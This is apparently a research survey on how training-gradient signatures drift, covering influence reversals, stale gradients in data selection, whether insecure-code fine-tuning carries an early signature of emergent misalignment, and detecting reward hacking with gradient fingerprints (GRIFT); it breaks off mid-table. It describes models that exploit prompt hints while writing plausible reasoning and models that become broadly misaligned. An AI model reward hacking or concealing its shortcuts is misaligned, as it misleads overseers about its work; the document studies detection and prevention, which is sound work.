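A LoRA adapter has its own early phase before the slow one, even though fine-tuning starts from a trained model and these networks started from random weights. The adapter has two matrices, A and B, and B usually starts at zero. The gradient for A contains B as a factor, so it also starts at zero and appears only as B grows. This is the same situation as f = abx starting from a = 0. The adapter's gradient therefore has to change direction at the beginning of training, whatever the data are.

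### Influence that changes sign

A model can also learn in stages, picking up one ability after another. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that a training example's influence on the model must change between stages and can reverse.

The Bayesian influence function measures influence without computing a gradient for each example. The method starts from a checkpoint, takes many small noisy training steps with a pull back toward the checkpoint, and records every example's loss at each step. The score for examples i and j is minus the covariance of their losses. If the losses rise and fall together, the score is negative, and training on i should help with j. The score is closely related to the gradient scores because, when the noise is small, each loss changes by about the dot product of its gradient with the noise. The covariance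 of the losses is then roughly gᵢᵀ Σ gⱼ, where Σ is the covariance of the noise. Equal noise in all directions gives gradient similarity, and noise with covariance proportional to the inverse of the Hessian gives the influence function.

Lee and colleagues then suppose that the model is moving from an old solution to a new one, and treat the weights as a mixture that has a share π in the new solution. The covariance splits exactly into two parts:

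Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = (1 − π) Cov_old + π Cov_new + π(1 − π) Δᵢ Δⱼ.

The first two terms are the average covariance within each solution. In the last term, Δᵢ is the difference in example i's average loss between the old solution and the new one. The last term is zero before and after the transition and largest halfway through, when π is 0.5.

Suppose the covariance is 0.1 within both solutions, and the new solution lowers i's loss by 1 and raises j's by 1. When the new solution's share is 10%, the total covariance is 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01. At 50% it is −0.15, and at 100% it is 0.1 again. Example i helps with j before and after the transition but hurts in the middle. The reversal is permanent only if the covariance within the new solution has the opposite sign from the covariance within the old one.

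The experiments are more persuasive than the derivation, whose link to real training is weak. The formula describes a spread of weights over two solutions, but a training run has one set of weights at a time. Lee and colleagues call this the main theoretical gap. The pull toward the checkpoint may also stop their noisy steps from ever reaching the other solution, in which case they would not observe the last term directly.

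### Dogs and sparrows

The first experiment uses a small network that Saxe and colleagues studied in 2019. It learns which of 15 features belong to each of eight living things. The network has two layers and no nonlinearity between them, so it is a matrix version of f = abx. It learns to tell animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats.

Lee and colleagues found that the dog example helps the network learn about sparrows early in training, when the network is learning what animals have in common. It hurts later, when the network is learning how mammals differ from birds, because the dog's features are then the wrong ones for a sparrow.

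Gradient similarity reverses in the same way. Because each living thing has its own input, the dot product of the gradients for dog and sparrow equals the dot product of their remaining errors times the dot product of their hidden activations. With three features (moves, has fur, has wings), the dog is (1, 1, 0) and the sparrow is (1, 0, 1). While the network predicts nearly zero for everything, the dot product of the errors is close to 1. Once it has learned about animals in general, it predicts (1, 0.5, 0.5) for both. The remaining errors, right answer minus prediction, are then (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), with a dot product of −0.5. The hidden activations of the two animals are still similar, so the dot product of the gradients is also negative, and a training step on the dog makes the network worse at sparrows.

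Lee and colleagues checked their measurements by retraining the network without the dog and comparing the other examples' losses with those of the full run at every point in training. The differences rose, fell and changed sign in much the same way as the influence scores. This check isn't fully independent, because they chose their sampler's settings to match the retraining results as closely as possible. But influence functions with a standard correction for flat directions changed in a similar way, and so did a formula derived from the network's known learning curve.

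In a second, more direct check, they removed the dog for only 100 passes at a time, starting at different points in a run of 10,000, and measured the other examples' losses during that window. Removing the dog hurt the learning of the cat most around pass 3,000 and helped it most around pass 6,000, so the same example had opposite effects depending only on when the network saw it. For the sparrow, the most sensitive period came earlier, since the network separates birds from mammals before it separates cats from dogs.

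### Brackets and repeated patterns

Lee and colleagues found reversals in language models as well. They grouped tokens by their role in the text and averaged the influence between groups at checkpoints of Pythia-14M, a public model with 14 million weights. Very early in training, learning from opening brackets improved the model's predictions of closing brackets, and vice versa. This effect soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. As with the dog and the sparrow, the two groups share a broad category, which the model learns first.

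They also studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text, a model with this ability predicts B after the next A. Influence between tokens in such patterns began to strengthen around step 128, peaked around step 30,000 and then declined. This matches earlier findings about the circuit behind the ability.

To test whether timing matters causally, Lee and colleagues trained a transformer with three million parameters for 15,000 steps and gave induction tokens four times their usual weight during one 500-step window. All runs had the same initial parameters and data order. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed the ability or prevented it from forming properly. It made little difference from step 2,000 to 2,500, and it sped up learning in the windows that began at steps 4,000 and 5,000. With that help, the ability appeared as early as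 about step 5,000, instead of around step 7,000. The influence measured in the ordinary run had predicted which windows would help. The researchers seem to have done only one run per window, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

These reversals also create a problem for scores that add up an example's influence across checkpoints, such as TracIn. If an example helps early and hurts later, the two contributions can cancel. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the sum may still be a fair estimate of the total effect, but an example with a score near zero could have mattered a great deal at two different times.

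### Drift in ordinary fine-tuning

Gradient directions seem much more stable during fine-tuning on ordinary tasks. Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, compared the gradients themselves. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for two passes on 10,000 examples of instructions and answers, saving a checkpoint every ten steps. At each checkpoint they computed the gradients of 1,000 examples that the model had not trained on, then averaged the cosine similarity between each example's gradients at different checkpoints. They did the same for several benchmarks. The directions changed substantially in the first steps, then quickly stabilized.

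This is direct evidence of an early change, which LESS had only inferred from benchmark accuracy. Nikdan and colleagues apparently trained all the model's weights, so the geometry of LoRA can't be the only reason for the early turn. The component that all gradients share is a minor concern here, because the comparison is between single examples rather than averages.

The learning rate is a bigger concern. Nikdan and colleagues lowered it steadily to zero, as is common in fine-tuning. Late checkpoints therefore have similar weights, and similar weights have similar gradients. The gradients may have settled partly because the weights had almost stopped changing.

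### Scoring with old gradients

Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing LESS, Selecting Better*, measured how drift affects the ranking of examples. They asked how many of the gradients in LESS one could reuse from an earlier checkpoint to save compute.

They trained LoRA adapters on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-1B and scored pools of 10,000 examples, half of them grade-school math problems and half general instructions. In most tests the target set was 100 math problems. Scores from gradients that were 40 steps old had a rank correlation of 0.952 to 0.991 with scores from fresh gradients, but they missed 10% to 22% of the examples in the true top tenth.

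The rank correlation and the overlap of the top tenths didn't move together. The two lowest rank correlations, 0.952 and 0.969, came from tests with a general-knowledge target, where the overlap was above average. Early in training, from step 40 to step 80, the rank correlation for Qwen was still 0.91, but the overlap had fallen to 0.63.

The pool is half math problems and half general instructions, which probably inflates the rank correlation. If the true scores put every math problem above every general instruction, a score that did the same but ordered each half at random would already have a rank correlation of 0.75 with them. An overall correlation of 0.91 would then correspond to only 0.64 within each half. Real scores may not separate the halves so completely, but with the math target, the 1,000 highest-scoring examples were all math problems.

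The overlap fell further as the gap between checkpoints grew:

| Model | Steps | Gap, in steps at the full learning rate | Top-tenth overlap with old gradients | After recomputing 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, one pass | 40 to 80 | about 20 | 0.631 | 0.931 |
| Qwen, one pass | 80 to 120 | about 10 | 0.856 | 1.000 |
| Qwen, three passes | 80 to 160 | about 60 | 0.736 | 0.992 |
| Qwen, three passes | 80 to 240 | about 100 | 0.702 | 0.985 |
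| Qwen, three passes | 80 to 320 | about 120 | 0.688 | 0.981 |
| Llama, one pass | 40 to 80 | about 20 | 0.855 | 1.000 |
| Llama, one pass | 80 to 120 | about 10 | 0.889 | 1.000 |

The third column is a rough calculation from the learning-rate schedule, which falls linearly to zero, so 40 steps near the end of a run move the weights much less than 40 steps near the start. The overlap is 0.856 after 40 steps and 0.688 after 240, but the 40-step gap comes from a run that had nearly finished, while the longer gaps come from a run that was far from finished.

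Even so, the learning rate doesn't explain the early instability in Qwen. The ranking degraded more between steps 40 and 80 than between steps 80 and 320, although the first interval involved only about a sixth as much learning. Some of this could come from Adam, since the scores use its running averages, which are still adjusting early in a run. Llama showed much less early instability.

Su and colleagues did not compare drift with the effect of changing the target set. Using a different sample of 100 math problems might also have replaced 10% of the top examples.

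### Old training gradients, fresh target

Su and colleagues reused only the gradients of the candidate examples. They recomputed the gradient of the target set at every new checkpoint, which takes little compute because the target set is small. Their results therefore don't show that a signature from step 80 still works at step 120. A filter that computes a harmful direction once and keeps using it also freezes the signature, which adds a second source of drift.

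Reusing only one side is usually a weaker test than reusing both, except when training rotates all gradients together. In that case, old candidate gradients and an old target would still give exactly the right ranking, but old candidate gradients would not match a fresh target. The high rank correlations therefore suggest that training caused no large common rotation after step 80, at least in the directions that matter for the target.

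A mixed score also has a meaning of its own. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, asked how the final model would differ if the run had skipped example z at step s and otherwise continued with the same data. To a first approximation, the loss on q would be higher by

ηₛ g(q; θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) g(z; θₛ).

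Here T is the last step, I is the identity matrix and Hₖ is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step k. The formula pairs the old gradient of z with the final gradient of q. The factors between them describe how later training changes the push from z. Each later step shrinks that push along directions in which the loss curves upward. After 500 later steps, less than 1% of the push remains in a direction where the learning rate times the curvature is 0.01, while 95% remains where that product is 0.0001.

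Without these factors, the formula reduces to Su and colleagues' score, which uses old training gradients and a fresh target. That score roughly estimates how training on z at the old checkpoint affected the current model. A score that uses only fresh gradients estimates how training on z now would affect it. The first score is more relevant to explaining a behavior the model already has, and the second to choosing what to train it on next.

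Wang and colleagues also derive a version in which later examples with similar gradients reduce the influence of earlier ones. In their example, if a text on quantum computing appears early in training and many more such texts follow, the first one hardly affects the final model, because the model would have learned the same thing from the others. An influence function can't represent this, because it gives two copies of an example the same score wherever they occur in the run.

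In a Pythia-410M model trained on 1% of a large text collection, the average influence of a batch on the final model was high very briefly at the start, low for a long time, and then rose again toward the end. Selecting data carefully during less than the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of selecting it throughout. These results concern the size of the influence averaged over a batch, so we can't tell from them whether the same examples remained the most influential.

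### Recomputing only the top of the ranking

Su and colleagues' remedy for drift follows from where it does its damage. Since the overall order is nearly right, most low-ranked examples can keep their old scores, and only those near the top need new ones. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score every example with its old gradient and the fresh target gradient.
2. Recompute the gradients of the highest-scoring 30%.
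3. Fit a straight line that converts old scores to new ones, using the recomputed examples.
4. Apply the line to all the other examples, then select from the combined scores.

They also prove when this recovers the true top tenth exactly. Let τ be the lowest fresh score in the true top tenth, and suppose each converted old score is off by at most ε. Every example in the top tenth then has a converted score of at least τ − ε. Recomputing every example with a converted score at least that high therefore captures the whole top tenth, and no other example can displace any of it. If τ is 5 and ε is 1, for instance, it is enough to recompute every example with a converted score of 4 or more.

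Recomputing a selected 30% of the training gradients recovered the top tenth exactly in all seven tests from step 80 to step 120. For Qwen, this cut the time to compute the training gradients from 66 minutes to 18. Recomputing a random 30% recovered only about 90% of the top tenth, in some cases hardly better than recomputing nothing. When Su and colleagues repeated the procedure at three later checkpoints, up to step 320, the overlap stayed at 0.979 or higher.

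A low rank correlation between the old and new scores of the recomputed examples suggests that the old gradients have become unreliable. Across 14 intervals, this correlation stayed within 0.07 of the true overlap from old gradients alone. It was below 0.65 in the four cases where recomputing 30% recovered less than 95% of the top tenth, and above 0.68 in all the others. The overall rank correlation would not have revealed the problem, because it stayed above 0.9 even on the bad intervals where it was reported.

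But the warning can miss examples whose scores rise sharply. If an example scores near the bottom at step 80 and rises to the top by step 120, the procedure doesn't recompute it, so the check never includes its new score. The proof doesn't cover this case either, since it assumes a limit on the error for the entire pool. Also recomputing a small random sample would help detect such examples if there are many of them. Su and colleagues tried something similar with a random 5% of each group of equally old gradients, but they used the sample to improve the conversion, and the effect on overlap was mixed.

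A faithful ranking didn't guarantee a good selection. Qwen answered 26% of test problems correctly after training on the top tenth, compared with 39% after training on a random tenth. The fresh scores caused this poor result, not the drift. When Su and colleagues required equal numbers from both halves of the pool and a spread of prompt lengths, accuracy rose to 55% with fresh scores and 51% with partial recomputation. Retraining on an identical selection with another seed could shift the result by up to nine points, so it is hard to tell how much accuracy is lost by using partly old scores.

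### Can one checkpoint be enough?

Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Faithful Data Selection* that a single early checkpoint was enough for choosing image data. Their method swaps examples in and out of a starting subset to find one whose average gradient stays close to that of the full data, with no target behavior. A classifier retrained on 10% of a standard data set reached 69.6% accuracy when they computed gradients only after the first pass through the data, and 69.9% when they used 20 checkpoints. The differences were just as small for larger subsets.

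This is weak evidence that gradients are stable. The method makes at most 200 swaps in a starting subset of 4,500 images (10% of the training pool), so more than 95% of the subset stays the same however many checkpoints are used. In a separate test, the swaps did not change the accuracy of a random starting subset, so extra checkpoints could hardly have improved accuracy. In LESS, where the scores determine the whole selection, four checkpoints did better than one.

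### Why short runs look stable and long runs don't

Slow drift in fine-tuning is consistent with sign changes in longer training. A short fine-tune moves the weights a small distance from a model that can already do most of what the data require. Su and colleagues' longest run had 396 steps at a low learning rate. The toy network and Pythia started from random weights and had to learn their categories one after another, and each new distinction changed whether training on one example helped with another.

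Shifts also occur on a larger scale during pretraining. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) scored examples by how far a training step on each would move the model toward its final weights. Across 18 models, literature scored higher early in training, and science and mathematics scored higher later. The remaining path to the final weights also changes during training, so the shift in scores reflects changes in what the model still has to learn as much as changes in the examples' gradients. Nikdan and colleagues expect gradients to shift so much over pretraining that selecting data once at the start would not be enough, and suggest selecting again periodically.

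The number of training steps is therefore a poor measure of how outdated a gradient is. The distance the weights have moved is a better one, and what the model learned along the way may matter more than either. Fine-tuning that teaches the model something new could take it through a transition in a few dozen steps.

The studies also made different kinds of comparison. Su and colleagues ranked large pools in which math was obviously different from everything else, a division that can survive a lot of drift. Lee and colleagues found reversals between closely related items, such as dogs and sparrows or opening and closing brackets. The model first learns the category that such items share, and later learns the one in which they differ. Insecure code with an educational request and insecure code without one are related in the same way. Any change in gradient sign during a short fine-tune is more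 likely between these two than between harmful advice and recipes.

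## Is the signature there before the misbehavior appears?

Ideally, a developer would screen a data set before training on it, using the original model's gradients. This works only if the signature of a misbehavior exists before the model misbehaves. Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about whether it does for insecure code. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf found that the first training step already favors broadly misaligned answers. Reddy and colleagues found little or no signal until the model had become misaligned.

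### The first training step

Nadaf studied one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before fine-tuning, none of its 400 sampled answers to the standard questions were misaligned, so counting bad answers couldn't reveal any early tendency. Nadaf used a log-probability margin instead. Each question, none of them about code, comes with two fixed answers of similar length, one that a judge model rated misaligned and one that it rated aligned. The margin is

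M = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer).

Each log-probability is a sum over the answer's tokens, measured in nats (natural-log units). Both answers come from the same three misaligned models, so a general change in writing style should affect them about equally. Across 195 such pairs, the untouched model's margin averaged −79 nats, meaning it assigned much higher probability to the aligned answers.

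The next ingredient is the step itself. Adam's running averages contain only one gradient at the first step, so dividing one by the square root of the other leaves just the sign of each entry. A gradient of (0.5, −0.01), for example, gives a step in the direction (−1, 1). If g_D is the average gradient of 64 examples from data set D, the first-step reading is

R = −∇M · sign(g_D).

R is the rate at which the margin M rises as the model takes its first step on D. Since the loss is minus the log-probability, ∇M equals the loss gradient on the aligned answer minus the loss gradient on the misaligned one. R is therefore a kind of gradient similarity whose target contrasts misaligned and aligned answers, much like the one Paulo and colleagues used.

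Nadaf compared insecure code with the same code framed as educational. The 195 pairs form 75 clusters, each sharing a question, and the reading was higher for insecure code in 69% of them. In a permutation test, the probability of such a difference arising by chance was about 1 in 10,000. The average difference was 1.3 million nats per unit step. The number is so large because a unit step would change every weight by 1. A step of one millionth would make a difference of 1.3 nats.

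The difference is also small, about 7% of the reading the two data sets share, and their readings correlate at 0.99 across clusters. Nadaf could detect the difference only by comparing the data sets on the same questions, which cancels whatever makes some questions easier to move than others. The test accounts for the choice of questions but apparently not for the choice of the 64 training examples, so another batch might give a somewhat different result.

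A second experiment supports the idea that the reading responds to implied intent. Nadaf used a form of inoculation prompting, adding a sentence to the training prompts to make the bad behavior less surprising. This lowered the reading by 1.5 million nats per unit step relative to adding a scrambled sentence of the same length. Nadaf did not check whether the models trained this way ended up less misaligned.

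### What the first step predicts

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on each data set with three seeds and measured the margin again at six checkpoints. Clusters with a higher first-step reading moved more, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. The slope of this relationship hardly changed between step 20 and step 375. This looks like a signature that exists before training and predicts where training will lead.

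Most of what the reading predicts, however, is unrelated to misalignment. The reading for one data set predicted the movement under the other nearly as well as under its own, as expected from the correlation of 0.99 between the two readings. Some questions have margins that move easily under any fine-tuning. By step 375, insecure code had raised the margin by 39.5 nats on average, and educational code, the control, had raised it by 35.0, nearly nine tenths as much.

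The flat slope is also less impressive than it sounds, because on insecure code the margin had already risen by 37.4 nats at step 20, out of an eventual rise of 39.5. So predicting the margin at step 375 is almost the same task as predicting it at step 20. Nadaf reasonably concludes that no later transition created the relationship. But the result doesn't show that a gradient direction lasted for 375 steps, because Nadaf computed the margin's gradient only once, on the untouched model.

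The absolute size of the reading doesn't track harmfulness either. To compare different kinds of data, Nadaf used the cosine between the first step and the margin's gradient:

- It averaged 0.0192 for insecure code.
- It was higher, at 0.0233, for harmless chat.
- It was highest, at 0.0316, when Nadaf kept the insecure answers but destroyed their match with the prompts.
- It was about 0.000003 for a random direction.

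Anything made from real text apparently raises the margin, and Nadaf could not identify why. In another experiment, Nadaf tracked the two answers separately and found that both became more likely. This counts against the natural guess that any fine-tuning makes the aligned answers less likely because they resemble the model's original style.

A filter based on these readings would remove ordinary chat before it removed insecure code. The readings are informative only when the compared data sets have nearly the same content.

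The first step is also a poor predictor of where training ends. Nadaf computed the same cosine for the total weight change of three fully fine-tuned, broadly misaligned models and got only 0.0028 to 0.0037, at most about a fifth of the value for the first step on insecure code. Part of the gap could come from the training data, since these models learned from bad medical, financial and sports advice rather than code. The small cosines mean that the direction in which a model becomes misaligned is mostly different from the one that raises the margin fastest at the start. The total weight change could still have had a large effect, because it is much longer than one step and the loss surface is curved over that distance.

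The margin also didn't predict what the models would write. After training, 1.8% to 5.2% of the answers from the insecure runs were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% from the educational runs. A rise of 39.5 nats from an average of −79 leaves the margin at about −40, where the typical misaligned answer in the test is still about e⁴⁰ times less likely than its aligned counterpart. The margin can therefore rise a lot without changing what the model says, although other misaligned answers may be much more likely than those in the test.

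### Before and after fine-tuning

Reddy and colleagues tested whether they could use gradients to pick out individual training examples. They used two models fine-tuned on insecure code, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model that Betley and colleagues released and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model that another researcher trained the same way. For each model, they scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how similar their gradients were, on average, to those of the model's own misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code.

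They repeated the test with gradients from the original models, before fine-tuning. The training examples and harmful answers stayed the same, so only the weights differed:

| Model | AUC before fine-tuning | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the relationship between insecure code and harmful answers does not emerge until the model is misaligned.

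For Qwen, this claim seems too strong. With 6,000 examples on each side, random variation among the examples would shift a chance-level AUC by only about 0.005, so 0.552 is clearly above chance for this set of harmful answers. The misaligned 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.604, so about half of the final signal was there before fine-tuning. Reddy and colleagues also tested smaller unmodified Qwen coding models, and the AUC rose from 0.507 for the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.590 for the 14-billion-parameter model, which is almost as high as for the misaligned model.

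In Mistral, by contrast, the harmful answers' gradients were slightly more similar to those of secure code than to those of insecure code before fine-tuning, and the order reversed afterwards. A filter built on the original Mistral would have been more likely to remove secure examples than insecure ones. One would expect this kind of sign change between closely related examples. It could happen if the misaligned model processes insecure code and harmful advice using shared features that the original model didn't use for both.

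But the rise in AUC may partly reflect which examples the models had already seen. The fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones, and training on an example changes its gradient whether or not the example is harmful. A model fine-tuned on secure code and scored against the same harmful answers would be a natural control, but Reddy and colleagues did not include one.

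Paulo and colleagues provide some evidence that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. They trained a model on equal amounts of good and bad advice, then computed curvature-corrected scores at its last checkpoint. The scores separated bad advice from good with an AUC of 0.917, although the model had been trained on both. This was an easier test, however, because bad advice resembles harmful answers much more than insecure code does. A classifier given only the text had an AUC of 0.9998 on the same data.

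Reddy and colleagues also suggest that the link between insecure code and, say, praise for a dictator is unusually indirect. It may therefore depend more on the state of the model than the link between ordinary fine-tuning data and unsafe answers does. This seems plausible, but they did not measure both links in the same model before and after fine-tuning, which would test it.

### Do the two findings conflict?

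The studies measured different things:

| | Nadaf | Reddy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code compared with | The same code, framed as educational | Secure code |
| Target | Misaligned answer minus aligned answer | Average over misaligned answers |
| Training gradient | Average of 64 examples | One example at a time |
| Result | Share of question clusters with a higher reading | Share of example pairs in the right order |

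A signal can be too weak to filter single examples and still strong enough to affect the direction of a training step, because averaging over many examples reduces the noise. Suppose that scores for secure and insecure examples follow bell curves of equal width that overlap so much that the AUC is 0.552. If we average the scores of 64 independent examples of each kind, the noise shrinks by a factor of eight, and the AUC for the averages is about 0.85.

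Pairing questions also makes Nadaf's result look stronger than it would as a ranking. Nadaf reports an effect size that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.54 when the insecure reading for one random cluster is compared with the educational reading for another. That AUC reflects variation between questions rather than training examples, so it isn't directly comparable with Reddy and colleagues' 0.552. But it does show that a highly significant result can still be close to chance as a ranking.

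The findings on Qwen are compatible, but the agreement is only rough because the two Qwen models differ in size and specialization. Nadaf also compared insecure with secure code and found a slightly but significantly higher reading for the insecure code, which is consistent with an AUC somewhat above 0.5.

The Mistral result is the main evidence against the idea that the signature is there from the start. If its AUC of 0.431 reflects harmfulness, averaging over 64 examples would give an AUC of about 0.08, and a first training step on secure code would favor the harmful answers more reliably than one on insecure code. The reversal could instead be an artifact of the target, because Reddy and colleagues did not subtract the gradients of harmless answers. Measuring Nadaf's margin on the original Mistral would help show which explanation is right.

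*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) computed the cosines among the gradients of 400 insecure and 400 educational examples in a model before fine-tuning. Comparing only the training data in this way can show that the two data sets push the weights in different directions, but it can't show which one pushes toward harm without harmful answers as a target.

I would expect a weak signature in some untouched models and none, or a reversed one, in others.

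### Is there a sudden turn in between?

If the signature changes between the untouched and the misaligned model, it could change gradually or all at once. The misbehavior itself often appears late. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout 40-step fine-tuning runs on insecure code. The last checkpoint before any broad misalignment usually fell between steps 8 and 24, and by then the models had acquired, on average, 93% of their eventual skill at writing insecure code. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill.

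This timing could make a signature taken from the untouched model less reliable. If skill tracks the loss, the model's errors on the insecure examples are already much smaller by the time misalignment appears. The gradients that produce the misbehavior may therefore look very different from those of the first step.

Turner and colleagues reported a sudden change in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned models with very small LoRA adapters, and, as Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe the work, found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behavior along with a turn in the adapter's direction. To detect a turn at step t, they compared the adapter's weights v at that step with the weights five steps earlier and five steps later:

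cos(vₜ₊₅ − vₜ, vₜ₋₅ − vₜ).

The cosine is −1 if the weights move in a straight line, 0 if they turn at a right angle and 1 if they reverse. For example, if the weights go from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1), the two differences are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so the cosine is 0.

This measures a change in the direction of the training updates, not in the signature of harmful answers. It is also sensitive to noise, because each difference adds up only five updates. If their random parts are large compared with the part they share, the cosine moves toward 0 even when the average direction stays the same. A peak could therefore mean that the average direction changed or that the updates became noisier.

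Rao and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and risky financial advice. They trained the model on bad advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The cosine peaked near step 200 of the first phase, but they found no such peak in the later phases and no connection between the peak and the rate of misaligned answers. In all phases the cosine rose and fell in waves, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. They conclude that this measure may give no insight into the model's behavior.

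Rao and colleagues' evidence against a transition also has gaps. The cosines come from runs with a single small adapter, but the misalignment rates they compare them with come from runs with larger adapters throughout the model. In their first experiments, the model stayed aligned when they trained it on bad advice for the second time. They traced this to the good answers being much longer than the bad ones, and the model became misaligned again once they matched the lengths. They don't say whether the cosines come from these earlier runs. If they do, we would expect no peak in the third phase even if the transition were real, because the model did not become misaligned. Nadaf also objects that Rao and colleagues give no baseline for how much the cosine would vary by chance.

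Even a real turn might not coincide with the change in behavior. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026), a speculative paper, cites work by Arnold and Lörch in which behavior shifted well after the gradients were longest. A more direct test than any of these would be to compute the gradients of harmful answers at closely spaced checkpoints, before and after misalignment appears.

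### Reward hacking, one checkpoint at a time

For reward hacking, researchers have tracked gradients through training. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, studied models that find the right answer through a loophole while writing out plausible reasoning. Their method, Gradient Fingerprint or GRIFT, has five steps:

1. Choose the five layers whose activations differ most from those of the layer before.
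2. Add LoRA adapters to these layers and compute the adapters' gradient for each of the model's answers.
3. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers with a random projection and scale it to length 1. The result is the answer's fingerprint.
4. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters, have a strong language model inspect the 16 answers closest to each center, and label the cluster with more genuine solutions as genuine and the other as hacking.
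5. Score every answer by its relative distance to the two centers.

For example, if an answer's squared distance is 0.8 to the hacking center and 1.2 to the genuine center, its hacking score is e⁻⁰·⁸ / (e⁻⁰·⁸ + e⁻¹·²), or about 0.60. GRIFT doesn't need a target set of known hacks because it uses the clusters instead.

Wang and colleagues used three tasks. In math and coding, the prompts contained a disguised hint that gave away the solution. The researchers counted an answer as a hack if the model was right when given the correct hint but wrong when given a false one. In multiple-choice logic puzzles, the model could guess, and a judge model checked whether the reasoning supported the answer.

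They measured detection with F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, and ranges from 0 to 1. For math and code, they also checked how many answers in each cluster were genuine:

| Task | Training step | F1 | Genuine answers in the cluster labeled genuine | Genuine answers in the cluster labeled hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 5 | 0.77 | 80% | 36% |
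| Math | 10 | 0.76 | 82% | 34% |
| Math | 15 | 0.67 | 75% | 23% |
| Math | 20 | 0.16 | 47% | 4.5% |
| Code | 75 to 375 | about 0.8 | 55% to 59% | 9% to 10% |
| Logic | 5 to 25 | 0.83, falling to 0.77 | – | – |

TRACE, a method that cuts the reasoning short to see whether the model already has the answer, scored about 0.6 on logic and code. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 0.4 on logic and 0.1 on code. On math, clustering the model's activations instead of its gradients scored 0.61 to 0.66 in the first 15 steps.

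F1 is hard to interpret here because it depends on how common hacks are and on whether the aim is to find hacks or genuine answers, which Wang and colleagues don't specify. On logic, 78% of answers were hacks by step 30, so labeling every answer a hack would give an F1 of 0.88 for finding hacks, while labeling every answer genuine would give 0.36 for finding genuine ones. A score of 0.77 would therefore be poor for finding hacks but good for finding genuine answers. The clusters are clearer evidence that the fingerprints contain real information, since genuine answers were at least twice as common in one cluster as in the other at every checkpoint.

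The F1 for math fell to 0.16 at step 20, when 92% of answers were hacks. Wang and colleagues explain that their clustering method tends to form clusters of similar size, so it splits the hacks between them instead of isolating the few genuine answers. But the share of genuine answers at step 20 was still ten times as high in one cluster as in the other, which is hard to reconcile with such a low F1 unless the two figures come from different samples. On logic, the fingerprints formed roughly two groups at step 10 but three at step 25, which two clusters can't represent well.

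At each checkpoint, Wang and colleagues collect new answers, compute new gradients, form new clusters and label them again. None of their results, including those in the appendices, use cluster centers from an earlier checkpoint. GRIFT therefore shows that hacks and genuine answers are repeatedly separable during training, but not that the same direction separates them each time. One could test this by using the centers from step 10 to score the answers from step 15, with the same adapters and random projection.

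GRIFT also can't find a signature before the misbehavior begins, because a hacking cluster can't form without hacks in the sample. Its advantage is detecting hacks while they are still hard to recognize from the text.

The method can reduce reward hacking without a lasting signature. Wang and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over and sampled new answers to the training problems. They kept the answers that were correct, used GRIFT to remove likely hacks, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. They did the same with TRACE and with random selection. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved, counting only answers that did not depend on the hint in math and code:

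| Training | Math | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped early, no fine-tuning | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuned on answers chosen by TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuned on answers chosen by GRIFT | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| Reinforcement learning continued | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4 | 36.5 | – |

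GRIFT did best on all three tasks, but the tests were small. With 440 math problems, each percentage has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so GRIFT's 2.1-point lead over TRACE could easily be chance. Its 7.4-point lead over random selection on code is more convincing, at about twice its standard error. On math, 88% of the answers that GRIFT selected were genuine, compared with 71% for TRACE. GRIFT also had the benefit of 32 labeled answers, which TRACE does not use.

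In this procedure, the clusters only have to be right for one set of answers from one checkpoint. The fingerprints can drift during later fine-tuning without affecting the selection, because Wang and colleagues have already chosen the answers.

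## Do other seeds and other models give the same signature?

To filter training data, researchers compute scores on one trained model, remove the highest-scoring examples and train a new model on the rest. The scores are useful only if they also hold for the new training run, which has its own seed and may start from a different model.

### Small networks trained from scratch

Early results were discouraging. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small image classifiers on about 800 to 1,000 examples, either handwritten zeros and ones or the handwritten letters A and B. They then changed only the initial weights or only the order of the data, and compared the training images' scores for each of 200 test images. Each cell gives the result for digits, then for letters:

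| Score | Rank correlation, new initial weights | Top-tenth overlap, new initial weights | Rank correlation, new data order | Top-tenth overlap, new data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
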